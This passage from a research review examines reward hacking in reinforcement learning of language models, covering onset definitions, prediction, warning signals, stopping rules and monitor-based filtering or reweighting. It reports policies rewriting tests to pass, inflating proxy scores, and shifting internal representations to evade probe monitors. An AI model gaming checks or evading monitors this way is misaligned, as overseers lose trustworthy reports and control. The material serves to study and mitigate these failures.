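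Testing a proxy on a stored set of answers can give the wrong impression of how it will perform in training. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories, using AI judges that picked the better of two stories. Some judges reasoned before giving a verdict, and others gave only the verdict. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed set of stories at every size tested, but policies trained with the verdict-only judges reached a higher peak gold rating in seven of eight matched settings.

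One reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters agreed with the gold model on 83.2% of the fixed set, up from 60.0% before it was trained as a judge. The policy trained on the more accurate judge reached a gold Elo rating, based on head-to-head comparisons, of 803. By step 460 its rating had fallen to 501, below the 542 of the policy trained on the less accurate judge. The reasoning and verdict-only judges were trained differently, so the experiment doesn't show that reasoning itself makes a judge easier to exploit.

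### Defining when reward hacking begins

The peak of a noisy curve is hard to locate, especially during training. Several studies instead define an onset, the training step from which a run counts as reward hacking.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes experiments with a known flaw in the reward. The proxy was the score from an ordinary AI judge, called the clean score, plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge detected a particular feature: certain words, a warm closing phrase, praise of the answer itself, or a fixed structure. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on instruction-following tasks and on health questions, with a bonus for one feature per run. Reward hacking emerged in six of the eight runs.

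Two smoothed measurements determine the onset. The first is the average gap between the proxy score and the clean score, with a threshold of 0.08, 0.10 or 0.12. The second is the share of the highest-scoring answers that visibly contain the shortcut, with a threshold of 15, 20, 25 or 30%. The researchers specified the resulting 12 pairs of thresholds in advance. For each pair, the candidate onset is the first step at which both measurements reach their thresholds. The reported onset is the most common candidate.

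| Task and rewarded feature | Onset (step) | Range over the 12 pairs | Odds ratio in the first 60 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health, warm closing | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| Health, certain words | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| Health, self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| Instructions, certain words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| Instructions, fixed structure | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| Instructions, self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

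The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in successful and unsuccessful answers early in training. A value below 1 means it was less common in successful ones. Within each task, onset came later when the ratio was lower. A likely reason is that training reinforces a feature more quickly if it already tends to occur in successful answers.

In most runs the choice of thresholds made little difference to the measured onset, but the fixed structure spread so gradually that its onset could fall anywhere within a 142-step range, depending on the thresholds. To check that people could recognise the shortcuts, five of the researchers rated 120 answers on a three-point scale without knowing which stage of training they came from. All five agreed on 85 answers, and nearly all the disagreements were between neighbouring points on the scale.

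The two measurements are not fully independent because both track how common the shortcut is. The proxy is the clean score plus a bonus of 0.5, so a gap of 0.10 means that 20% of answers earned the bonus. Neither measurement requires the clean score to fall, but separate tests show that quality did suffer. On a health benchmark, the policy rewarded for self-praise scored 36.1, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 for a policy trained on the clean score alone.

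Other studies define onset differently, so onset steps are not directly comparable across studies. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) counts a model as reward hacking once answers that exploit a loophole outnumber correct ones, or once its rate of correct answers falls below half that of the untrained model. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) uses the first step at which at least half of all answers are hacks. If 30% of answers are hacks, 20% are correct and the rest fail without hacking, the run meets the first definition but not the second.

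The rubric experiments also tested whether AI systems could find the onset from training logs without seeing the clean score. The best system was an agent that compared early and late answers, formed a hypothesis about the shortcut and narrowed down when it had spread. Its estimates were off by a total of 120 steps across the six runs, 82 of them in the gradual fixed-structure run. Simpler monitors, which judged sampled steps one at a time, missed three of the six cases, and giving them the proxy score didn't help. However, the agent had the complete log of each finished run, so the experiment didn't test whether it could detect the onset during training.

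### Predicting onset before training

Deng and colleagues tried to predict, before a run starts, when the proxy will stop tracking the goal. They collected 325 training runs on programming problems, covering 33 "recipes", or combinations of model, task order and other settings. Each problem had a loophole. In some, the policy could pass with wrong code by writing its own test function. In others, it could see the example tests and write code that returned only the expected outputs.

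For each problem, the SimHack simulator tracks the probabilities that the policy answers correctly, hacks, or does something else. It doesn't model the policy's parameters. Each simulated step draws answers from these probabilities and then adjusts them according to the rewards, using patterns fitted to a few real runs. A hack on one problem can therefore raise the simulated chance of hacking on others. Repeating the simulation gives a range of likely times for hacking to begin.

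The researchers fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then used it to predict when hacking would begin in a 4-billion-parameter model under eight new recipes. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average. Estimates from five real runs of the same recipe were off by 23.5%, because onset varies so much from run to run. The simulator also predicted well which recipes would lead to hacking sooner, with a rank correlation of 0.85 between predicted and actual onsets.

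A higher rate of hacking before training did not reliably mean an earlier onset. Generating more answers per problem could make the onset earlier, presumably because the policy was more likely to find a rare hack. Starting with easy problems also led to earlier hacking than many other task orders. In real training, four orders that the researchers designed and selected with the simulator had onsets 96.6% later on average than four standard orders.

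These predictions depend on earlier runs with the same set of problems and on a detector that can label every answer as a hack or not, so the simulator can't predict a kind of hack that nobody can yet detect. An answer labeled as a hack can also be correct. In the first kind of problem, a correct solution still counts as a hack if the policy adds a test function that is too easy to pass. This labeling is reasonable for studying cheating, but it can place the onset of hacking before any fall in the true reward.

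### A proxy that never tracked the goal

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters to answer yes-or-no legal questions. The proxy rewarded only citations, legal jargon and length. The true reward was +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer. During training, the smoothed proxy score rose from −0.5 to +1.7, while the true reward stayed close to zero.

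On 320 test questions, accuracy fell from 50% to 7.2%, mainly because the share of questions answered in the required form fell from 90% to 10.9%. The answers had grown to fill the limit of 256 tokens (pieces of words), so the final line with the verdict often didn't fit. Sahoo and Shenk can't yet tell whether the model had also learned to avoid committing to a verdict.

Most of this collapse isn't visible in the true reward, which stayed flat. Before training, the model got 50% of the questions right and 40% wrong, for an average true reward of 0.10. Afterwards it got 7.2% right and about 3.7% wrong, for an average of about 0.035. Random guessing and not answering both average zero under this scoring, so a model can go from guessing to not answering without any change in the true reward. The rate of properly formatted answers was a much clearer sign of the collapse.

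Sahoo and Shenk also tested two signals that combine the proxy and the true reward. The first, a rolling correlation between them, stayed near zero throughout, so there was no drop to detect. The second is the gain in proxy score minus a scaled gain in true reward. It ended at about 1.1, but its scale comes from the first tenth of training, when the researchers assume that the two rewards move together, and in this run they apparently never did. Checking the proxy against correct answers before training could have caught the problem with less work.

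### A judge that kept tracking correctness

Some learned proxies do not fail during an experiment. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters on mathematics problems. A much larger judge estimated the probability that each answer was correct, without seeing the reference answers. They adjusted these probabilities using 1,024 labelled answers from other models, then left the judge unchanged for 100 training steps.

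One experiment compared all 25,600 answers from a training run with the answer key. The judge's average calibration error, the typical difference between its stated probability and the actual share of correct answers, was 0.074. The error was 0.141 for a judge built on the same underlying model but read in the usual way, from the probabilities of its next word. The gap between the reward and actual correctness stayed stable throughout the run. Accuracy on a separate test rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% after training on the answer key itself. Random rewards raised accuracy by only 0.65 points.

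The result shows that a fixed judge can remain reliable while the policy changes, at least in a short run with a judge much larger than the policy. The task was also easier to judge than most, because each problem had one correct final answer. A hundred steps may be too few to reveal a slow failure, because four of the six onsets in the rubric experiments came after step 100, although steps in different set-ups aren't equivalent. When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on problems that the model usually got wrong, the judge became overconfident, giving answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct when only 17% were.

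### Comparing the warning signals

| Signal | What it needs | What it can miss or misread |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | Answer probabilities from the current and starting policies | Whether a change is good or bad |
| Gap between proxy and gold score | Gold scores for fresh answers, on a comparable scale | Errors that both scores share |
| Accuracy on fresh answers | Gold or human choices between pairs of fresh answers | A harmful kind of answer that is still rare |
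| Disagreement between scorers | At least two different scorers | Flaws that all the scorers share |
| Output features | A known feature to count, or a sample of normal answers | New exploits, or ones that were already common |

KL divergence is the easiest signal to obtain. If developers keep the training method and proxy the same, the KL divergence at which earlier runs peaked is a useful guide to when the proxy may stop tracking the goal. It's much less useful after a change of method, reward model or data. As the heavy-tailed example in the previous section showed, a low value doesn't prove that the proxy still tracks the goal.

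The gap between proxy and gold scores is a more direct measure, but a growing gap doesn't necessarily mean that training has become harmful. Part of any high proxy score is luck or error, so the proxy can overstate progress while the true reward is still rising. Developers should check whether the gold score has stopped improving.

Measuring accuracy on fresh answers can reveal a problem that a stored test set misses, but it requires a steady supply of new labels. With 400 labelled pairs, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a fall from 65% to 55% but too large to detect the start of a slow decline. Accuracy can also fall harmlessly if a trained policy's answers become so similar that they are hard to rank.

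Measuring disagreement between scorers requires no gold labels, but it works only if the scorers make different mistakes. Ono and colleagues tested a training method that lowers the reward when three reward models disagree. The resulting policy won only 6.1% of comparisons with human-written summaries, fewer than before training. The method used disagreement to correct the reward rather than to detect failure, but the result suggests that the three models often shared the same errors. In another example, from the rubric experiments, the policy trained to praise itself on instruction-following tasks scored well below the cleanly trained one on an instruction-following benchmark (23.7 to 33.3) but higher on a general benchmark marked by an AI judge (10.5 to 8.5).

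Output features are easy to track when developers know what to look for. In the legal experiment, average output length rose from 136 tokens near the start of training to 250 in the second half. But checking whether case names looked plausible did not help, because every name that Sahoo and Shenk extracted from the trained model's answers passed. Only a search of a case database could have exposed any invented ones.

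Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) describe a more general feature test in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*. They train a reward model to compress each answer into a short list of numbers that keeps what matters for human preference. They then measure each new answer's distance from the starting policy's answers, and flag it if such a distance would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Developers could use the share of flagged answers as a warning signal to decide when to stop training.

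Across four language models and 15 datasets, reward-hacked answers tended to stand out in this way. The test needs no gold labels during training, but it requires this special kind of reward model. It may also flag good answers of a new kind, and could miss a bad kind that was present from the start, such as the padded answers in the earlier three-answer example. The experiments used GPT-4 to identify which answers were hacked, so an exploit that GPT-4 didn't recognise would not count against the method.

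No single signal is both easy to measure and reliable. KL divergence and output features are easy enough to measure throughout training, and a sudden change in either is a good reason to collect gold labels on fresh answers.

### What a gold score cannot show about human goals

Most of these experiments measure how far a proxy moves away from another score, which may itself differ from what people want. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design leaves out any mismatch between the labels and human intentions. They mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. A gold model trained on the same kind of feedback would have given this behavior a high score.

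When a learned model produces the gold score, distribution shift can affect that score too. Raychev and colleagues used a gold judge that was trained on votes on Reddit stories and agreed with 79% of the votes on stories it hadn't seen. But people wrote all of those stories, and nobody measured how well the judge agreed with readers about stories written by a heavily trained policy. A follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive.

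The choice of gold model can also change the apparent size of an effect. Ono and colleagues trained a policy with their own reweighting method and used three models to assess it. Its summaries beat the human-written ones 60.0%, 78.5% or 43.7% of the time, depending on the model. The method beat ordinary training under all three models, so the comparison between methods is more trustworthy than any of the percentages.

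Errors that the gold score shares with the proxy are the most serious problem, because they make overoptimisation seem to start later or be milder than it really is. Shared errors are likely when both scores come from similar models. In the rubric experiments, for instance, the same Qwen model served as both the clean judge and the biased one. Checking against an answer key avoids shared errors, but it only tests whether the final answer is right.

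Gao and colleagues also warned in 2022 that their curves might not hold for systems that could deliberately manipulate the proxy, which they thought their own models were too weak to do. Such a system might behave differently when it could tell that the gold score was in use, which would make the measured true reward too high.

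## Experiments on suspending the proxy

Developers can suspend a faulty proxy by ending the whole run, switching off the reward for one kind of task, or dropping single answers. The mathematical theory is clearest for ending the run, while dropping single answers has been tested the most on language models. There is hardly any direct evidence on switching off the reward for one kind of task.

### Ending the run

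*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) gives a geometric explanation of why optimizing a proxy can first raise and then lower the true reward, and uses that explanation to derive a rule for when to stop.

A policy can be described by a list of numbers giving how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. The policy's average reward is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that situation. Each policy is therefore a point in space, and the possible policies together fill a solid shape with flat faces. A reward function corresponds to a direction in this space, and a policy earns more the further it lies in that direction. The proxy and the true reward are two directions with some angle between them.

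Suppose training always moves the policy in the direction that raises the proxy score fastest. Inside the shape, this is the proxy's direction, and if it is less than 90° from the true reward's direction, the true reward rises too. Eventually the policy reaches a face and has to move along it, in the direction that still raises the proxy score fastest. If that direction is more than 90° from the true reward's, the true reward falls while the proxy score keeps rising. Each new face turns the path further from the proxy's direction, so the risk grows as training continues.

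For example, suppose a policy chooses among answers A, B and C, which have invented true rewards of 1.0, 0.8 and 0 and invented proxy scores of 0.8, 1.0 and 0. Because the policy makes only one choice, the list of frequencies is just its probabilities of choosing A, B and C.

| Stage | A | B | C | Mean proxy score | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
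| C reaches zero | 44% | 56% | 0% | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| End | 0% | 100% | 0% | 1.00 | 0.80 |

At first, training replaces C with the two better answers, A and B. Once C is gone, the only way to raise the proxy score is to replace A with B, which lowers the true reward.

Developers don't know the direction of the true reward, but they may be able to assume that it lies within some angle θ of the proxy's. Let φ be the angle between the proxy's direction and the next step of training. In the worst case, the true reward lies on the far side of the proxy from that step, at an angle of φ + θ to it. The step can therefore lower the true reward only if φ + θ is more than 90°, which is the same as cos φ < sin θ. Developers can calculate cos φ from the proxy alone, so they can stop training before the first step for which

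(gain in proxy score) / (distance the policy moves) < sin θ · |R|

Here |R| is the length of the proxy reward vector, excluding any part of the reward that no change of policy can affect. The left side never increases along the path of fastest ascent, so once one step fails the test, all later steps fail too. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the policy at this point has the highest guaranteed true reward of any policy on the path.

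In the example, |R| is 0.75 and the angle between the two rewards is just under 22°. With θ = 22° the limit is 0.28. The proxy score rises by 0.75 per unit of distance until C reaches zero and by 0.14 afterwards, so the rule stops training exactly at the peak. With θ = 10° the limit would be 0.13, and training would continue to the end. But if the proxy had been perfectly accurate and the developers had still assumed 22°, they would have stopped at a true reward of 0.91 instead of 1.00.

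Karwowski and colleagues tested the stopping rule in small simulated environments, such as grids, trees and a walk beside a cliff. Across 30,400 combinations of environment, proxy and settings, fully optimising the proxy made true reward fall from its peak in 19.3% of cases. The rule prevented every such fall, but it gave up true reward in other cases. The average loss ranged from 10% in randomly generated environments to 44% in the cliff walk. In the random environments the median loss was only about 0.1%, so a minority of runs accounted for most of the average loss.

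The loss is large because the rule is pessimistic. It stops training when one of the possible true rewards is about to fall, even though most of the others would still rise. For the runs in which a fall did occur, the researchers fitted a line relating the size of the fall to the reward lost by stopping. On that line, stopping is better than continuing only if continuing would have lowered the true reward by more than about 21% of its range. The runs are widely scattered around the line, but the rule is clearly better suited to cases where a fall would be very harmful than to cases where it would be only mildly harmful.

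The rule is hard to apply to large language models. The list of frequencies would need an entry for every possible next word after every possible text, although developers could estimate the list from samples. They would also need a trusted measure of the true reward to estimate θ. If their bound on θ is too small, the guarantee no longer holds.

Real training may also take a different path. In the earlier example with careful, brief and padded answers, the angle between proxy and true reward is about 105°, so moving straight in the proxy's direction would lower the true reward immediately. But training with a KL penalty raised the true reward at first.

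A simpler approach is to end the run when a held-out measure peaks, but that measure may fall from the start. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) reports best-of-n experiments in which any selection by the proxy lowered the true reward.

Karwowski and colleagues also describe a method in which developers pause training at the stopping point, use a resource-intensive evaluation to obtain a better proxy with a smaller θ, and then resume. They prove that this method reaches the best policy if further evaluations can shrink θ to zero.

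### Switching off one kind of task

No published experiment seems to have switched off the reward for one kind of task partway through a run and kept training on the rest, but a few related results suggest what might happen.

In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on number puzzles in which it could cheat by rewriting the test. For comparison, they trained another copy only on ordinary programming problems without a loophole, as if the reward for the puzzles had been off from the beginning. This copy didn't learn to cheat, but it improved only slightly at the puzzles. On HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems, it improved from 60.5% to 75.1%. How much a policy loses when developers switch off a task therefore depends on how much it can learn about that task from the others.

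Leaving a faulty task in training can also impair learning on sound ones. When Ward and colleagues made half of the puzzles impossible to cheat on and said so in the prompt, the policy could keep learning from that half even if it always cheated on the other. But in a small sorting task where the two kinds of prompt were hard to tell apart, the policy tried to cheat on every prompt and did not learn to sort. Suspending the faulty prompts would probably help most in cases like this.

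Changing the mix of problems before training can also reduce hacking. Wong, Engels and Nanda tested this in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems that it could pass by writing its own test function. Before training, it solved 20% of the hard set and 49% of an equally large easy set. Without monitoring, all ten runs on the hard set and 60% of runs on the easy set ended in reward hacking.

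Across all monitored and unmonitored runs, hacking also began about 70 steps later on average on the easy set. The researchers doubled the length of the easy runs to check whether hacking was only delayed, but its frequency barely changed. Among policies that hacked, those trained on the easy set still did about 4% better on the same test problems.

A likely explanation is that a hack stands out less when many honest answers succeed. Suppose a policy writes 16 answers to a problem, one of them a successful hack. If all the others fail, the hack's reward is 3.9 standard deviations above the group's average. If eight honest answers also succeed, it is only 0.9 above, so training reinforces the hack much less. Problems that the policy can rarely solve honestly are therefore the natural candidates for suspension, at least until the policy improves.

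Developers could also find tasks to switch off by measuring how often the untrained policy hacks each one. Deng and colleagues estimated these rates from 256 or 1,024 answers per problem. Any list of hackable tasks is likely to be incomplete. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a language model trained for coding, describes removing leaked solutions from the training tasks and then deliberately searching for ways to cheat. The search found many that the developers had not seen in training and that their cleanup had missed.

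### Dropping single answers

To drop individual answers from training, developers need a monitor, which is a program or model that flags likely reward hacks. They then leave each flagged answer out of its group's average reward and do not train the model to make it more or less likely. Alternatively, they can keep the answer and subtract a penalty from its reward.

In this example, a model gives four answers to a programming problem. One correct answer and one hack each earn 3.5 points, and two wrong answers each earn 0.5 because their code runs. The table shows how far each reward is from the group's average, which determines how strongly training makes that answer more or less likely.

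| Treatment of the flagged hack | Correct answer | Hack | Each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| Penalty of 3 points | +2.25 | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| Dropping | +2.0 | No push | −1.0 |

Penalizing flagged answers makes the hack less likely, whereas dropping them only avoids making it more likely. This difference matters more when the monitor misses some hacks. If the monitor catches 90% of them at random, a hack earns an average of 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8 points under the penalty. If developers drop flagged answers instead, only the missed hacks count, and each earns the full 3.5 points. *Steering RL Training* (2025), an earlier study by Wong, Engels and Nanda, points out that even the penalty can fail here, because 0.8 is still more than the 0.5 points for an honest wrong answer.

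In the 2026 study, Wong and colleagues compared dropping with two kinds of penalty, using ten runs per setting. The fixed penalty was the same for every flagged answer. The graded penalty was proportional to the monitor's score, so nearly every answer was penalized to some degree. One monitor was a probe, a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activations, and the other was an AI judge that reads only the answer.

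Policies learned to evade both monitors. When the penalty came from the probe, they did so partly by changing their internal representations, so that the probe no longer scored the same hack as suspicious. The researchers measured this drift by running the probe on the same answers twice, once with the trained policy's representations and once with the original model's. In runs with the basic probe penalty, the score was on average 0.24 lower with the trained policy, on a scale from 0 to 1.

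Dropping flagged answers prevented this drift completely, but policies still found reward hacks that the probe would have missed from the start. Dropping brought no benefit with AI judges, so Wong and colleagues recommend it only for probes. Avoiding drift is still useful because developers can't use a probe that has stopped responding to hacks to detect later ones. In one run with a strict probe penalty, the policy never started hacking, but the share of known hacks that the probe could detect fell from 89% to 48%.

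Stronger penalties suppressed more hacking but led to more drift. With a graded penalty at twice the normal weight, 40% of runs also collapsed into useless answers, such as a program that only printed a greeting, because these escaped the penalty. Dropping, like a weak penalty, puts little pressure on the policy either to change its internal representations or to stop hacking.

The 2025 study found a similar trade-off with three runs per setting. Hacking rose above 20% in four of the runs where flagged answers were dropped, but in only one where they were penalized. But policies trained with dropping solved 2.3% more problems at the same monitor accuracy, since an honest answer flagged by mistake was ignored rather than punished.

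Wong and colleagues also tried their recommendations in two other settings, with ten runs each. The first was medical advice, where the proxy gave half a point for agreeing with a patient's wrong suggestion. With a more sensitive probe, easier questions and dropping, hacking fell by 22.4 percentage points compared with unmonitored training, to the level seen in training without the loophole. Medical performance fell by only 1.2 points.

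In the second setting, the policy wrote short biographies, and the proxy gave double weight to the amount of detail, which encouraged invented facts. The same three changes reduced hacking by only 9 points. Separate tests showed that dropping and easier prompts made matters slightly worse. The probe caught only about 30% of the hacks that emerged, so most stayed in training. A fixed penalty from a stronger, more sensitive judge reduced hacking by 86.2 points in the same setting.

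A monitor with a systematic blind spot is a particular problem. Ward and colleagues trained a very small model in six simple environments where the monitor could never detect some kinds of hack. In one, the model earned extra reward for adding words such as "actually" and "indeed" to its answers, but the monitor never flagged "indeed". Across the six environments, both dropping and penalties nearly eliminated the hacks the monitor could detect, but the hacks it couldn't detect remained common. The researchers had chosen environments in which penalties would fail, so the results don't show how often real monitors have such blind spots.

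### Lost learning, biased samples and lasting habits

Dropping answers leaves less data for each update, and an oversensitive monitor can drop a large share of them. In one run from *Steering RL Training*, a probe came to flag more than half of all answers. Correct answers were rare, so the few hacks that slipped through had a large influence on the smaller batches, and hacking soon took over. In the successful medical experiment, however, performance hardly suffered, even though its sensitive probe flagged 48% of innocent answers in a separate test.

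The answers left after filtering are also a biased sample, even if the monitor makes no mistakes. Wong and colleagues tested a perfect monitor that dropped every successful hack, and four out of ten runs still ended in reward hacking. They counted an answer as a hack only if the policy had replaced the test and its code failed the real one. Correct answers with a replaced test stayed in training and earned the full reward, so the policy kept learning to replace tests. In the 2025 study, none of the three runs with perfect labels ended in reward hacking, but they were half as long. If each run had a 40% chance of ending in hacking, all three would avoid it about 22% of the time.

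A policy can learn to hack even from answers that contain no hacking. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025) used GPT-4o mini to solve programming problems with an instruction that encouraged hacking. After removing all the hacks, partly by hand, the study trained other models on the remaining answers without the instruction. GPT-4o hacked more after this training. About a third of the remaining examples still contained reasoning about how to pass the tests, which the training probably reinforced along with the honest answers. But GPT-4.1, which had often hacked before the training, hacked less afterwards. The models learned by imitating examples and not from a reward, so the effect could be different in reinforcement learning.

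These results show that it matters which answers are dropped. Dropping every answer that touches the test function, whether or not it succeeds as a hack, would remove the biased examples in the coding experiment. But it would also remove some correct solutions and require developers to know which behaviour leads to the hack.

Suspension also may do little about habits a policy has already learned. After unmonitored training in the 2025 study, the model hacked 79% of test problems and replaced the test on another 14% that it had solved correctly. If developers then drop these answers, the reward doesn't train the policy out of the habit. The KL penalty still applies to dropped answers and pulls the policy back towards the original model, but its coefficient in the 2026 experiments was only 0.001. None of these experiments suspended the reward after hacking was established, so they don't show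 whether the habit would fade.

Removing hacks from the training data also won't necessarily remove a model's existing tendency to hack. Ward and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate recorded solutions to programming tasks, after filtering out every hack. When a prompt told the model to look for loopholes, it hacked about 30% of the tasks, roughly the same share as before training. This result comes from a single training run and 99 test tasks.

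If developers resume training on the same proxy, the policy may return to the same exploit. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) describes simulations in which researchers repeatedly added rules to close loopholes while a model searched for new ones. Over 100 rounds in five environments, exploitation continued unless a patch repaired the reward function itself. Later answers often used the same trick, adapted to the wording of the new rules. Suspension can give developers time to repair the proxy, but they may still have to train the exploit out of the policy or restart from an earlier copy.

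## Experiments on reweighting the proxy

Reweighting keeps a faulty proxy in use, whereas suspending it also stops any useful learning it still provides. Developers can reweight the human comparisons used to train a reward model, the individual answers in each policy update, or the separate rewards that make up a total score.

### Reweighting the reward model's training data

Ackermann and colleagues propose Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling to correct the lasting error identified by their inconsistency proof. They retrain the reward model with importance weighting, which gives more weight to comparisons between answers the current policy is likely to produce than to comparisons between answers it now rarely produces.

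Each stored comparison consists of a prompt x and two answers, y₁ and y₂. Its weight is

w = [π(y₁|x) / π_start(y₁|x)] × [π(y₂|x) / π_start(y₂|x)]

where π is the current policy and π_start is the policy that wrote the answers. People's choice between two given answers doesn't depend on which policy wrote them, so the old labels remain valid. On average, the weighted error on the old comparisons equals the ordinary error on comparisons drawn from the current policy.

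The weights change with every policy update, but retraining the reward model that often would take far too long. The method therefore works in stages:

1. Train the reward model on the original comparisons with equal weights.
2. Train the policy against it for 100,000 answers.
3. Compute how probable each stored answer is under the current policy, work out the weights, and retrain the reward model on the same comparisons.
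4. Make the current policy the new reference for the KL penalty, then train for another 100,000 answers.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4.

In the earlier example with careful, brief and padded answers, heavy training raised the share of padded answers from 5% to 65%, so each padded answer has a weight of 13. A careful answer has a weight of 0.67 and a brief one 0.1. With unlimited comparisons, these weights would make the earlier length-only reward model penalise length instead of rewarding it.

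With limited data, a few rare answers dominate. The effective sample size, a standard measure of this problem, is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. By this measure, 1,000 single labels in the example carry as much information as about 116 equally weighted ones. In a comparison, the weights of the two answers multiply, so 1,000 independently drawn pairs carry as much information as only about 13 equally weighted pairs. On average, two or three of the 1,000 pairs contain two padded answers. Each of these has a weight of 169, and together they make up 42% of the total weight.

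The measure can understate how precisely the reweighted data determines a particular model's fit. Comparisons between equally long answers don't affect the fit of the length-only reward model, so the huge weights on padded pairs don't disturb it. For this model, 1,000 old pairs determine the fit about as precisely as 200 fresh ones. But if the original data contains no padded answers, reweighting can't supply the missing information.

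The problem is much worse for language models, because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If each of 50 tokens becomes 20% more likely, the answer's weight is about 9,100. Ackermann and colleagues therefore limit the weights and then raise them to the power 0.001. In the three-answer example, that power alone would narrow the pair weights from a range of 0.01 to 169 to a range of 0.995 to 1.005, and the length-only model would still favour padding. Weights for long texts vary more than this, but raising them to such a small power still removes most of the correction required by the theory.

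The method nevertheless performed well in the main experiments, where a gold model labelled about 278,000 pairs and judged the results. On Reddit summaries, a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model trained in three stages had a win rate of 73.6% against the reference summaries, compared with 62.9% for ordinary training on the same number of answers. Three other models gained between 9 and 28 percentage points. On chat prompts, the two models tested gained only about 3 points. Retraining the reward model twice lengthened a run from 549 to 653 minutes.

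Much of the gain may come from the moving KL reference rather than from the weights. In a separate single-run comparison, ordinary training won 59.6% of the time, moving only the reference raised this to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. The comparison doesn't include a reward model retrained with equal weights, which would have isolated the effect of the weighting. Using powers up to 0.03, which flatten the weights much less, brought no consistent improvement. The best evidence for the weights comes from a two-dimensional toy task without flattening, where the corrected reward model led to a nearly optimal policy while ordinary training stalled.

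The method also requires the probabilities that the starting policy gave to the labelled answers, so developers who buy or download comparisons from unknown models can't compute the weights.

### Reweighting single answers

Ono and colleagues leave the reward model unchanged and reweight the policy's answers during training. They argue that reward hacking often happens because the reward model gives an answer's advantage (its reward minus its group's average) the wrong sign. Their method, SignCert-PO, therefore gives less weight to answers whose advantage could change sign with a small error.

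The last layer of a typical reward model turns a list of features into a score by multiplying each feature by a learned number and adding up the results. Let A be an answer's advantage, and let D be the distance between its features and the average features of its group. The smallest change to the layer's numbers that could reverse the sign has the size

Δ = |A| / D

The method multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε is the size of error the developers want to guard against. Suppose ε is 0.2 and two answers both have D = 4. An answer with an advantage of 2 has Δ = 0.5, so its advantage shrinks to 1.2. An answer with an advantage of 0.4 has Δ = 0.1, so its advantage becomes −0.4, and so training now makes that answer less likely. In practice, developers choose what share of answers to reverse this way, and the program sets ε to match.

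The table gives win rates (%) against reference answers, as judged by gold models. BSPO, a competing method, discourages outputs the starting policy would hardly ever produce, and AdvPO lowers the reward where it estimates that the reward model is uncertain.

| Task and policy | Before training | Ordinary training | BSPO | AdvPO | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 40.4 | 47.0 | 60.0 |
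| Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 78.3 | 58.1 | 66.0 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 50.0 | 69.1 | 72.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 63.1 | 90.0 | 91.2 |
| Chat, Qwen 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 31.3 | 36.0 | 48.6 |
| Chat, Qwen 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 43.8 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

SignCert-PO had the highest win rate in five of the six settings and barely increased training time. It helped most where ordinary training did badly. On summaries with Qwen 1.5B, it was no better than ordinary training and much worse than BSPO. It also still needed the KL penalty, since the gold score collapsed under a very weak penalty with or without the reweighting.

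The best share of answers to reverse varied widely between models. For Pythia 1B, the win rate rose from 20% with a tenth of the answers reversed to 60% with four tenths reversed. For Qwen 1.5B, it fell from 66% with a tenth reversed to 54% with half reversed. Ono and colleagues chose this share and the rival methods' settings by the gold model's win rate on the evaluation prompts, so developers without a trusted measure would have to guess.

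The method is also better suited to uncertain errors than to confident ones. In the three-answer example, before training, padded answers score 0.34 above the average, careful ones 0.14 above and brief ones 0.16 below. If all three have D = 1 and ε is 0.1, the advantage of padded answers falls to 0.24 and that of careful ones to 0.04. The ratio of the two advantages grows from 2.4 to 6, so the reweighting would favour padding even more strongly.

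Unusual features could prevent this by making D large for padded answers. Ono and colleagues show this effect in a small constructed task where the hacks have the highest proxy scores and the most unusual features. In their language-model experiment, though, D differed little between answers with high and low weights, and the lowest weights went mainly to answers close to the group's average. A version that ignored D still reached a 54.3% win rate on summaries with Pythia 1B, compared with 60.0% for the full method.

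SignCert-PO acts on the policy update, so developers can combine it with a reweighted reward model. For Pythia 1B, off-policy correction alone gave a win rate of 57.6%, and combining it with SignCert-PO gave 62.3%. Both figures come from single runs, so the small gain over SignCert-PO alone is uncertain.

### Reweighting the components of a reward

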